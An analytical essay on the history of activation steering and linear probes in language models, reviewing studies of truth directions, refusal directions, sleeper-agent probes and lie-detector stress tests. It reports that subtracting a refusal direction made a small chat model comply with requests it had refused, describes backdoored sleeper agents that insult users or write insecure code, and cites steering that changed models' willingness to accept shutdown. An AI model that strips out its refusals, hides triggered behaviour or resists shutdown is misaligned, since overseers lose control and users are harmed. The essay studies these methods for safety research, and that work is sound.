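A language model from 2023 usually has more parameters than one from 2019 and was trained on much more text, so comparing the two doesn't show what caused a difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, separated these factors for factual relations such as countries and their capitals. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the subject to its activation for the object. They then tested whether edits based on the map changed the model's answer, for example from one capital to another. They also counted how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text.

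The two measurements correlated at 0.82. Once the average pair in a relation had occurred together often enough, the edits worked more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |

Training longer helps only because it exposes the model to the rarer pairs more times. Relations between very common names were already linear after the OLMo models had trained on 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the 2 trillion used to train the 7B model.

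This is the clearest threshold in any of the experiments, and it is in the amount of data. It may be lower for larger models, since OLMo-1B needed four times as many occurrences as OLMo-7B. But GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo-7B despite being almost as large, and Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to settle the question. Common relations may also be simpler than rare ones, in which case the effect attributed to frequency would be due to simplicity.

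If the pattern holds for older models, GPT-2's main handicap was its small training set. OpenAI trained it on about 40 GB of web text, around a twentieth of the collection that EleutherAI used for GPT-J. If both collections had the same mix of topics, a pair that occurs 2,000 times in the larger one would occur about 100 times in the smaller one. Repeated passes over the text would raise the count, but many facts that were linear in GPT-J could still have occurred too rarely in GPT-2's training to become linear.

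Results from a small 2024 model support the same view. Billa subtracted a refusal direction at a late layer of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has fewer parameters than GPT-2 XL, and the model complied with requests it had previously refused. Meta had trained the model on trillions of tokens and then trained it further as an assistant. A model this small can evidently have a usable direction for a behaviour that matters to alignment, but GPT-2 XL could not have had this refusal direction because nobody had trained it to refuse.

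### Threshold or slope

For everyday categories, the evidence suggests that linearity improves gradually with model size and levels off early. Doubling the average logit-lens accuracy in Pythia took a 43-fold increase in size, and the measured effect of steering hardly changed above 410M parameters. The count of steerable concepts rises in jumps because it uses a 10% cut-off, which would turn even a smooth rise into jumps. Common facts do seem to have a threshold, but it depends mainly on how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. For refusal, the measured effect shrinks as chat models grow.

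The best evidence for premise 2 is how models represent truth across topics. Transfer between topics improved from the 7B to the larger Llama 2 models, and only the 70B model represented both kinds of number comparison along one axis. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the change was sudden or gradual. But the difference in means gave only slightly more control at 70B than at 13B, which suggests that the change was gradual, at least above 13B.

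A threshold between 7B and 13B would also fail to explain when this research began, because researchers started publishing on truth directions using models no larger than 7B. Contrast-consistent search used GPT-J, and Li and colleagues steered the smallest LLaMA. If those models were good enough for this work, a suitable model was already available in June 2021, when GPT-J was released.

Premise 2 is more plausible for models the size of GPT-2 XL, but none of these size series includes it. Given its small training set and the surface clusters in Llama 2 7B, a fair guess is that a probe could use GPT-2 XL's activations to separate true from false statements about well-known cities, but that the same direction would fail on number comparisons. Testing this with Marks and Tegmark's published statements would probably take less than a day. Running the same test on EleutherAI's saved checkpoints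 from Pythia's training would show whether transfer depends on model size or on the amount of training text.

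## Would early experiments have taught anything about alignment?

According to premise 3, finding a direction for true statements about cities in GPT-2 XL in 2020 would have taught researchers little about alignment. Alignment researchers want to know whether an AI system deceives people, flatters them or resists correction, and GPT-2 XL was a base model that continued whatever text it received.

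In 2023 Turner listed three conditions that he thought would together be enough for a steering vector to make a model behave much more helpfully:

1. The weights already encode the machinery for helpful behaviour.
2. Some direction in activation space engages that machinery more strongly without disrupting the model's other abilities.
3. Some pair of inputs produces activations that differ mainly along that direction.

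Turner's first condition is about behaviour, whereas premise 2 of the precondition explanation is about directions. Steering can strengthen something a model already does, and Turner concluded that it could never fully replace training with human feedback. Subramani and colleagues showed that one fixed vector can make GPT-2 write a particular sentence, but it is hard to see how such a vector could add a habit of weighing honesty against a user's approval.

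Turner also described a test that a colleague, Tristan Hume, had suggested. Researchers tell a capable model a secret, such as "I hate dogs", and instruct it to reveal the secret only to someone who gives a password. They question the model until they are sure it keeps the secret. Then they add an "I can't keep secrets" vector and see whether the model reveals it. Turner gave a competent team a 65% chance of making this work within eight months. With GPT-2 XL, the team would probably never have reached the step of adding a vector, because the model followed instructions too poorly to keep a secret.

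### What the older models could do

GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT were all base models at release. The table compares them on behaviours that matter to alignment. Nobody ran the same tests on all three, so some entries are judgements.

| Behaviour | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J and OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing hostile or toxic text | yes | yes |
| Repeating popular falsehoods | yes, among many random errors | yes |
| Answering factual questions | sometimes | often, with a suitable prompt |
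| Following instructions | poorly | unreliably |
| Flattering the user | only as part of a text it continues | only as part of a text it continues |
| Refusing harmful requests | no trained tendency | no trained tendency |
| Accepting or resisting changes by its developers | only as part of a text it continues | only as part of a text it continues |

Size alone did not make models follow instructions reliably. Meta reported that the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out.

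A base model can write a scene in which a computer flatters its owner or begs not to be switched off, and a steering vector might make such scenes more common. Researchers would learn from this which stories the model writes, but not how a deployed assistant treats its users, since there was no assistant. Toxicity is an exception, because toxic text can do harm no matter who is supposed to be speaking.

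### Truthfulness before and after chat training

Truthfulness lies between these cases, because a base model can answer a question truthfully or falsely without having a stable character. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make three models more truthful: LLaMA-7B and two chat models that other groups had made from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. All three are the same size, so the experiment gives some idea of what chat training adds.

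"Inference-Time Intervention" used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether people in the Middle Ages thought the Earth was flat. Each question comes with several true and false answers, making 5,918 question-answer pairs. The researchers ran LLaMA on every pair and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best one reached 83.3% accuracy.

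Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy and changed only the top 48 of the model's 1,024. For each of these, they replaced the output z with

z' = z + α·σ·θ,

where θ is the direction of the difference in means (true minus false), σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves 3 units towards "true". They repeated the shift for every token the model wrote. An α of 15, which they chose after trying a range of values, pushes a head far outside its usual range, and they could afford this partly because they left most heads alone.

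A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In all the results below, the researchers found the directions using one half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 30.5% → 42.3% | 31.6% → 45.1% |
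| Alpaca (chat) | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% |
| Vicuna (chat) | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% |

Steering raised LLaMA's main score by about 12 points, Alpaca's by 33 and Vicuna's by 23. Before steering, Alpaca was hardly better than LLaMA, so chat training alone had done little for its truthfulness, but it seems to have made the model much easier to steer. However, steering also changed Alpaca's next-token predictions more than twice as much as LLaMA's, and Vicuna's about five times as much, so the chat models may have gained more partly because steering disturbed them more.

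The gain for LLaMA shows that chat training isn't strictly necessary for this kind of work. GPT-J was released in June 2021 and TruthfulQA a few months later, so a similar experiment was possible from that autumn. But its results might have looked unimpressive beside prompting. In a comparison using 5% of the questions, putting example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt raised the main score to 49.5%, steering raised it to 43.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%.

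The directions also helped a little on questions from other sources. Without further tuning, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on a set of real Google queries and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions. This is better evidence of a general tendency towards truth than the TruthfulQA score. But the gains are small, and Li and colleagues said the method was nowhere near sufficient to ensure truthful answers.

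### Behaviours that need an assistant

Rimsky and colleagues studied behaviours that are harder to show in a base model. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition, applies the difference in means to multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that doesn't. The researchers average the difference between the activations at the two letters and add the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They used between 290 and 1,000 questions per vector, whereas Turner used a single pair of prompts.

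The questions address the model directly. One proposes making it use more slang and asks, "Do you consent to this change?" Agreeing counts as corrigibility, or accepting correction from people. The question makes sense for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to answer as an assistant. GPT-2 XL might have continued the text with a yes, a no or a third option, but none would have shown whether it accepts correction.

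The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, over 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | .20 | .22 | .39 |
| Corrigibility | .45 | .57 | .83 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | .42 | .54 | .78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | .44 | .49 | .66 |
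| "Survival instinct" | .28 | .35 | .63 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | .56 | .63 | .60 |
| Refusal | .56 | .78 | .86 |

Adding the vector worked for six of the seven behaviours, but it slightly reduced the seventh, sycophancy. The "survival instinct" label is misleading, because in the published samples adding that vector made the model accept being unplugged and subtracting it made the model object.

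The pattern changed when the 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote free answers, which GPT-4 graded out of 10. The score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 and the score for sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26, but the score for refusal stayed at 4.62. A vector that changes the probability of an "A" or a "B" may therefore have no effect on the text a user would read, and a vector can also change the text without changing those probabilities.

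Steering also added to the effect of ordinary instructions. A system prompt telling the 13B model to be corrigible raised that score from .57 to .79, and adding the vector raised it to .93. Each vector took about five minutes to compute on one graphics card. Rimsky and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for this work at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. The arithmetic was no more advanced than in the experiments on GPT-2 XL, so much of the interest must have come from the behaviours they studied and the model they used.

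One of their results complicates the case for chat training. When they added vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2 7B to the chat version, the vectors still had a considerable effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. The base model must already have represented these behaviours in much the same way. This suggests that pretraining supplies most of the direction (Turner's second condition) and chat training turns the behaviour into a habit of the assistant (his first). GPT-2 XL may not have had the same directions, though, because OpenAI trained it on far less text.

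Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, depend on an assistant even more clearly. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter or to make things up. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak applied the same procedure to 50 traits and roles. For each, they wrote five prompts that tell the model to show the trait and five that tell it to do the opposite or stay neutral. They combined every prompt with 20 questions, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations.

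The recipe works only if the model takes on the trait when a prompt tells it to. If the model just continues the prompt as text, both sets of activations come from much the same behaviour, and the difference between them reflects little more than the wording of the instructions. A researcher could have computed such a vector from GPT-2 XL in 2019, but that model had no assistant character for the vector to represent.

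### Chat training as a separate precondition

Chat training was its own precondition because it arrived separately from both scale and open weights. OPT was as large as GPT-3 but had no assistant version, while Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has a refusal direction despite being smaller than GPT-2 XL. More generally, researchers have found that refusal in chat models depends on a direction in their activations, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists this result alongside those for truth and sentiment. GPT-J's weights were open for well over a year before outsiders could download any good instruction-following model.

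But chat training was possible, though laborious. Stanford researchers released Alpaca 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA, having fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on instructions and answers that they generated with an OpenAI model. Later that month, the software company Databricks used the same examples to fine-tune GPT-J, whose weights dated from 2021. The training took about half an hour on one machine and produced a model that followed instructions reasonably well. This suggests that the weights available in 2021 were good enough to make a simple assistant, but outsiders lacked the examples. Without a capable assistant to generate them, people would have had to write thousands by hand.

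A conversational version of GPT-2, DialoGPT, existed in 2019, but Microsoft had trained it on Reddit threads. It replied like a forum user and had no consistent tendency to be helpful or honest that a vector could strengthen.

Measuring the behaviours was another obstacle. Rimsky and colleagues took most of their questions from a collection that Anthropic published in December 2022, and generated the rest with GPT-4. Li and colleagues depended on TruthfulQA, from 2021. Someone in 2020 could have written a few hundred questions about flattery or shutdown, but for anyone who wanted to study more than topic and sentiment, that work would have added to c, the cost of an attempt in the earlier rule.

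### What a failure in 2020 would have meant

If a researcher in 2020 had tried to steer GPT-2 XL towards honesty and seen no effect, that would not have shown that the model lacked a direction for honesty, because work on later models shows several ways to miss one.

The researcher might have chosen the wrong layer. When Rimsky and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on questions about refusal, the refusing and complying answers separated visibly at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A vector computed at layer 13 worked well when they added it at several earlier layers but lost most of its effect around layer 17.

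The method could also have been too noisy. LLaMA's main score was 42.3% when Li and colleagues used the difference in means, but only 34.8% with the direction of the probe's weights and 33.4% with the direction from contrast-consistent search. Early researchers might not have thought a gain of a few points was worth pursuing.

A vector could also have failed because the examples were poor. Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of answers for each. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer lay further apart along the vector relative to their spread. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents them poorly. They can vary this way because the examples mix several things together or because the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a single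 line, and the failed vector looks the same in both cases.

A small calculation shows how little one failure would have proved. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that GPT-2 XL has a usable direction for honesty and that it doesn't, and that one attempt would find an existing direction 30% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the direction exists is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

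The estimate has fallen only from 50% to 41%. Five independent failures would bring it down to 14%, but one person's attempts are rarely independent, because people tend to reuse their examples and code. So F, the value of a failed attempt in the earlier rule, was probably small for a quick trial. It would have been larger for a careful series of trials over many layers and datasets, but that would also have taken more work.

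### Successes that prove less than they seem to

A success with honesty would also have been hard to interpret. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes for truth did well on statements like those in their training data but failed when the statements contained a "not". A researcher who hadn't tried negations would have reported that the probes detected truth.

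More capable models don't remove the problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They trained a logistic regression on plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They also included questions asked after the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the direction would track facts and not just whichever answer the model was supposed to give. Then they added up, over a set of questions,

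margin = (score of the factual answer) − (score of the false answer).

If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe now labels the false answer as factual.

This reversal happened in long conversations. In one, the model played a spiritual guide who explains chakras and finally calls itself a god. By the end, the margin had turned negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science. The direction also flipped back and forth when the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. A science-fiction story in the conversation had much less effect, so Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the representations follow the role the model is playing. Steering along a fixed direction could also have opposite effects at different points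 in a conversation.

This effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Someone who had tested the stability of a truth direction on GPT-2 XL might therefore have found it stable and wrongly concluded that the same held for larger models. This is probably the best support for premise 3, because results from a small model would have been misleading on a question that matters for detecting lies.

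Lie detectors have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers by the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to have hidden beliefs, which is closer to the case that worries alignment researchers.

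Steering is similarly uneven. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector pushed the model's answer the wrong way for many inputs. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so ease of steering seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak found that steering matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It was far worse than prompting at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They think a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply biographical knowledge, which agrees with Turner's first condition. Steering also made the output less coherent, with an average coherence score of 49.3 against about 88 for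 prompting. In a separate comparison of steering strengths, personality traits peaked lower than roles such as pirate or athlete, so the ranking of categories isn't settled.

Bas and Novak also found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045), which seems to contradict Braun. They may have measured different things, since Braun accounted for the spread of the examples. Either way, two years after the method became popular, researchers still couldn't confidently predict which vectors would work.

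### What an earlier start could have achieved

These doubts can also be used to argue against premise 3. If the methods are this unreliable, researchers needed time to find out how they fail, and they could have started on GPT-2. They could have learned several of the lessons without an assistant, by experimenting with topic and sentiment: that averaging many pairs works better than using one, that the difference in means steers better than a probe's weights, and that strong vectors ruin the text. Testing a truth probe on negated sentences takes only a list of sentences and a model that has learned some facts, so GPT-J would have been enough in 2021.

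Rimsky and colleagues built directly on the GPT-2 work. They list its weaknesses, including inconsistent results across behaviours and prompts, and present their larger datasets as a remedy. Their paper came seven months after the first results on GPT-2 XL, and Tan and colleagues' critique followed in 2024. If the same sequence had begun in 2020, the improved method would have been available, and some of its faults known, when Alpaca appeared.

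The time saved for later researchers could have justified the effort even if nobody learned anything about honesty from GPT-2 XL. Suppose an early start had saved ten of them a month each, or about 200 working days. With the 0.2 chance of success assumed earlier for GPT-2 XL, p·V is 40 days, well above the 10 days the attempt would have taken. These numbers are invented, but V was only 20 days in the earlier table because it included only what researchers would learn about alignment, not the benefit to the method.

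The time saved would probably have been smaller, for two reasons. First, researchers in 2021 who saw vectors fail on some inputs would probably have blamed GPT-2, and only the same failure in good chat models could show that the method was at fault. Second, an early result saves time only if later researchers use it. Three years after Dathathri and colleagues published their work on GPT-2, alignment researchers had still not turned it into a simple method or a critique of one.

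## What else could explain the delay?

The companies that trained the largest language models never had to wait for open weights. OpenAI had GPT-3 from 2020. Anthropic, founded in 2021, soon had large models too, and by 2022 both companies had trained assistants. If only access, scale and chat training were missing, simple probes and steering vectors should have appeared inside these companies first.

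### What the laboratories published

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how a group at OpenAI published the Circuits thread between March 2020 and April 2021. This series of posts explained parts of image networks in terms of their neurons and weights, although OpenAI had GPT-3 for most of that time. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Anthropic publishes a list of its interpretability team's work, so it is fairly easy to compare with outsiders' work. The table also includes two Anthropic results from 2024.

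| Date | Anthropic | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Framework for transformer circuits; tools for studying large models | |
| Mar 2022 | Attention heads that continue repeated patterns | |
| May 2022 | | Steering vectors from gradient descent |
| Sep 2022 | Toy models of how networks pack many concepts into few neurons | |
| Dec 2022 | | Contrast-consistent search |
| May 2023 | Notes on how networks distribute concepts over neurons | Steering with prompt differences |
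| Jun 2023 | | Steering towards truthful answers |
| Oct 2023 | Dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer | |
| Dec 2023 | | Difference in means on Llama 2 Chat |
| Apr 2024 | Linear probes for hidden bad behaviour | |
| May 2024 | Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet | |

No title on the team's list up to March 2024 mentions probes or steering, and these simple methods came from outside the team. The papers may still include small experiments that their titles don't mention. Dictionary learning also reads activations, but it requires training a second network.

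Anthropic's probes of April 2024 were about as simple as the method allows. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt makes them insult the user or write insecure code. To catch them, it built linear probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random triggering prompt above a random harmless one.

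This result came 28 months after the team had described its tools for large models and 16 months after contrast-consistent search. The precondition explanation is fair for this experiment, which needed sleeper agents for its probes to catch, because Anthropic published those only in January 2024. But steering an assistant towards flattery didn't require a sleeper agent, and Anthropic had assistants by 2022.

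### Secrecy, staff or taste?

The laboratories may have used these methods without telling anyone. Outsiders can't rule this out, but Anthropic's team was unusually willing to publish unfinished work. From May 2023 it posted regular updates and asked people to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A team that shared notes this rough would probably have mentioned a steering method that worked well. There is less evidence for 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had different publishing habits.

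A shortage of staff is a better explanation. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that the interpretability team had 17 people and had hired 10 during 2023, so it probably began that year with fewer than ten. In the January 2024 issue, the team wrote that growth had given it more bandwidth. But a first steering vector takes minutes to compute, so even a team of seven could have tried one.

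Turning a trial into a paper takes much longer. Gavin Leech, who worked with Turner on the paper about steering GPT-2 XL, was one of six people on its first version, *Activation Addition* (2023), and recorded 190 hours of his own time on it, or about 24 working days. A small team with other plans could reasonably have decided not to write a paper.

Anthropic's team had other plans, and I think these explain most of its silence. Elhage and colleagues had compared their aim to turning compiled software back into readable source code. A steering vector doesn't help much with that, because it can change a model's tone without showing how the model produces tone. The team also chose to start with small models and work up. It had tools for large models in 2021, yet it developed dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer and took another eight months to apply it to Claude 3 Sonnet.

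The team must have learned of steering early, because its leader, Chris Olah, gave Turner's team feedback on the GPT-2 XL results in May 2023. In April 2024, Olah's team reported a related experiment that doubled or removed single dictionary features in a four-layer transformer. These changes affected the model's predictions more than comparable random changes did, so the features could be used to influence the model. In a later comparison by other researchers, though, the simple difference in means steered models better than dictionary features did.

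At Anthropic, then, access, scale and chat training were not enough to produce early work on simple steering, because the researchers also had to want to do it. This is one company's record, and it doesn't show that outsiders could have done this work without good models.

### Arithmetic on words and faces

Nobody had to invent the arithmetic. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours, and found that the vectors the networks learned obeyed rough equations such as

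queen ≈ king + (woman − man).

Subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the result to the vector for "France" gave a vector close to the one for "Paris". By 2016, researchers were using a direction for gender to reduce bias in word vectors. Alignment researchers later tried something similar with whole models.

Work on images came even closer. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Larsen and colleagues found that directions among these vectors corresponded to visible attributes. White (2016) used the difference in means to compute a "smile vector", subtracting the average latent vector of faces without a smile from the average for smiling faces. Adding the smile vector to a new face's latent vector makes the face smile, and adding a larger multiple makes the smile broader.

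White also ran into the method's main weakness. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs he used, so a smile vector computed without accounting for that also made faces less masculine. He corrected this by balancing men and women in both groups.

Both kinds of arithmetic worked on vectors at the edge of a network, but *Deep Feature Interpolation* (2016) used the interior. Researchers took a network trained only to recognize images, shifted a photograph's internal features along a line, and converted the result back into a picture. The edits made people in the photographs look older, wear glasses or smile. Turner and colleagues name the work on words and smiles as forerunners of their own method, so the ideas behind it were at least three years old when OpenAI released GPT-2.

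But by then, language researchers had grown less excited about vector arithmetic. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the enthusiasm for single-word vectors as short-lived. Critics had shown that some of the vectors' interesting properties didn't affect the performance of systems that used them, and that the geometry often reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning. A researcher in 2019 who remembered the "king" and "queen" example may well have remembered the criticism too.

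### Would a running network tolerate the change?

Moving the arithmetic into a transformer required a further step, because the researcher has to change a computation that is still in progress. Word vectors are entries in a table, and after adding them the researcher only has to find the nearest word. An image generator's latent vector is an input, and the generator has been trained to produce plausible faces from a whole region of such inputs. In a transformer, dozens of layers still have to run after the change, attention spreads its effects to other positions in the text, and the model was never trained with such changes.

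It was reasonable to expect that changing a network's activations would produce nonsense. Turner's team remarked that most programs would not give sensible results if someone added numbers to their memory halfway through. Even after the maze experiments had worked, Turner listed reasons to have expected failure: the altered activations lay outside the usual range, the network was far from linear, and the goal of reaching the corner might have been mixed with information about the walls. One reader who made a forecast would have lowered his estimate of success from 85% to 70% if the team gave up after one try, and most of his doubt was about attention.

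Another reader had looked into editing models but gave up because edits were finicky and internal computations broke down. The maze results made this reader consider returning to it. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism kept someone away, but the pessimism seems to have come from seeing edits fail, so the methods may also not have been good enough yet.

Some of the surprise goes away with a little geometry. Suppose a later layer reads an unrelated property along a direction u, and we add c·d to the activation, with u and d both of length 1. The layer then reads

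u·(h + c·d) = u·h + c·(u·d).

The disturbance depends on u·d, which is typically about 1/√n for two random directions in n dimensions. GPT-2 XL's activations have 1,600 entries, so u·d would be about 0.025. Adding a vector of length 10 along d then moves the reading along d by 10 and the unrelated reading along u by about 0.25. Real concepts don't lie in random directions, and some overlap, but a large model has far more room for separate concepts than the two-dimensional example with friendly and hostile sentences.

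Anyone could have done this calculation in 2019, but a reader offered a version of it only after the results were out, in a comment on Turner's GPT-2 XL post. Theory was also unreliable. In the standard account, single entries in the residual stream have no special status, but Anthropic reported in March 2023 that this was false in practice, probably because of the optimizer used in training.

By December 2019, though, Dathathri and colleagues had shown experimentally that changing GPT-2's activations at every token could produce readable text on a chosen topic. An alignment researcher who knew their paper had little reason to fear that any interference would wreck the model. So low expectations can explain a long hesitation only if most alignment researchers hadn't read the paper.

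### Two communities

Two communities began studying language models' internals separately. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were probing networks for grammar by 2016, and by 2018 some were checking their probes by changing the activations. The NLP researchers held a popular workshop in 2018 and had their own track at the field's main conference in 2020. The second community, mechanistic interpretability, grew out of the Circuits thread and drew many people who cared about AI safety. It started with image models and moved to language models in 2021 without engaging the NLP researchers already studying them.

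Habit probably explains much of the delay. At a leading machine learning conference in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. Later, popular guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often began their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022. A student who followed one of these guides could miss the early probes and Dathathri's work.

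When the two groups finally met, many NLP researchers accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" existing methods, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes. The newcomers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Probing is now often classed as a mechanistic method, although it predates mechanistic interpretability.

A similar argument took place in the comments on Turner's GPT-2 XL post in May 2023. A reader asked for more discussion of earlier research, especially *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (December 2022). That paper's method subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then adds or subtracts the difference to change what a model does. The reader wondered what it meant for LessWrong that people there were praising an idea so similar to one already published elsewhere.

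Part of this was a misunderstanding, because the post's layout had hidden most of its related work. Turner pointed out that the post cited 14 papers, including those by Subramani and Dathathri. He also argued that task arithmetic differs from his technique because it requires fine-tuning, while his needs only forward passes.

A second critic wasn't satisfied. He saw all these methods as variations on one idea, which was to find a direction by training or averaging and then shift activations or weights along it. In his view, Turner's team had adapted a well-explored idea to a new use, and calling it a new way of interacting with language models could mislead people. He worried that others with the expertise to say so had given up on the forum. Yet he too was unsure of the literature, writing that he would be surprised if nobody had controlled text generation by modifying activations, but that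 he didn't know. Dathathri's paper, which had done this, had by then been public for over three years.

I think the second critic was right about the idea and Turner was right about the resources it required. If so, there is less of a delay to explain. NLP researchers steered GPT-2 almost as soon as they could, but alignment researchers didn't pick up the idea and simplify it until 2023. Turner's path fits this account, since he got the idea from studying a maze-solving network and found the related work afterwards.

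The communities still hadn't fully merged a year later. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* pointed out an earlier paper with closely related findings, including that middle layers are the most informative. One of the post's authors said they hadn't known of it, and added it to the related work. If researchers were still missing each other's papers in 2024, separation alone can't explain why simple methods took off in 2023.

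### Few people, and other agendas

The number of people working in the field did change. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, a third of them on its own team, and described the field as small but growing quickly. There must have been far fewer in 2020. With so few people, a good idea can go untried for years without anyone having judged it bad.

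Most alignment researchers were also busy with other work. Many were doing theory, and those who worked with language models often tried to train good behaviour into them with human feedback. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still generally treat interpretability and alignment as separate problems, using methods such as steering to check or control a model and other methods to specify how it should behave. Someone who thinks of alignment as specifying behaviour has no obvious reason to subtract one activation from another.

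### Did simple work go unrewarded?

Some people looked down on the method. *Random musings on theory of impact for activation vectors*, a LessWrong post in its favour, begins from the view that activation vectors are "a hack or a toy". The team submitted the GPT-2 XL paper to a major conference, but Leech's publication list still shows it as a preprint. That is weak evidence of disdain, since papers fail to appear at conferences for many reasons.

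LessWrong readers received the GPT-2 XL results warmly. One called them the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though he later ranked training with human feedback higher. The site's moderators featured the post, and a charitable fund had paid for the work. Rimsky and colleagues later won an award for a method that was hardly more complicated. So people who did simple work in 2023 got plenty of credit for it. Researchers may not have expected such credit in 2020, when Leong's complaint that the field overvalued genius would have been more apt, but nobody has shown that this stopped anyone from doing simple work.

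### Telling the causes apart

Each rival cause predicts something that we wouldn't expect if researchers were only waiting for better open models.

| Rival cause | Observation that would favour it | Has anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Researchers with private models and assistants publish no simple steering work | Yes, for Anthropic up to 2024; private experiments are unknown |
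| Low expectations | Forecasts or notes from before 2023 show that people expected failure and so didn't try | Barely; one reader gave up on editing models, and the known forecasts date from 2023 |
| Separate communities | NLP researchers steer a model years before alignment researchers try it on the same model | Yes, for GPT-2; how many alignment researchers knew of that work is unclear |
| Too few people | As the field grows, new methods appear on old models as well as new ones | Partly; Turner's team used weights from 2019 |
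| Weak rewards | Researchers had results before 2023 and shelved them, or funders refused to pay for such work | No |

Several of these gaps would be easy to fill. A search of alignment posts from 2020 to 2022 for mentions of Dathathri's paper would show whether people had read it and set it aside. Interviews with former OpenAI and Anthropic staff could show whether either company tried steering vectors and dropped them.

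### How the causes combine

The rival causes can also work together with the precondition explanation. Suppose N people could try an idea, each has a chance q of trying it in a given year, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected number of successes per year is then

N·q·p,

and the average wait for the first one is one divided by that number. The table uses invented values, with q fixed at 0.1 and the two values of p from the earlier example.

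| People (N) | Chance of success (p) | Successes per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 year |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | about 5 months |

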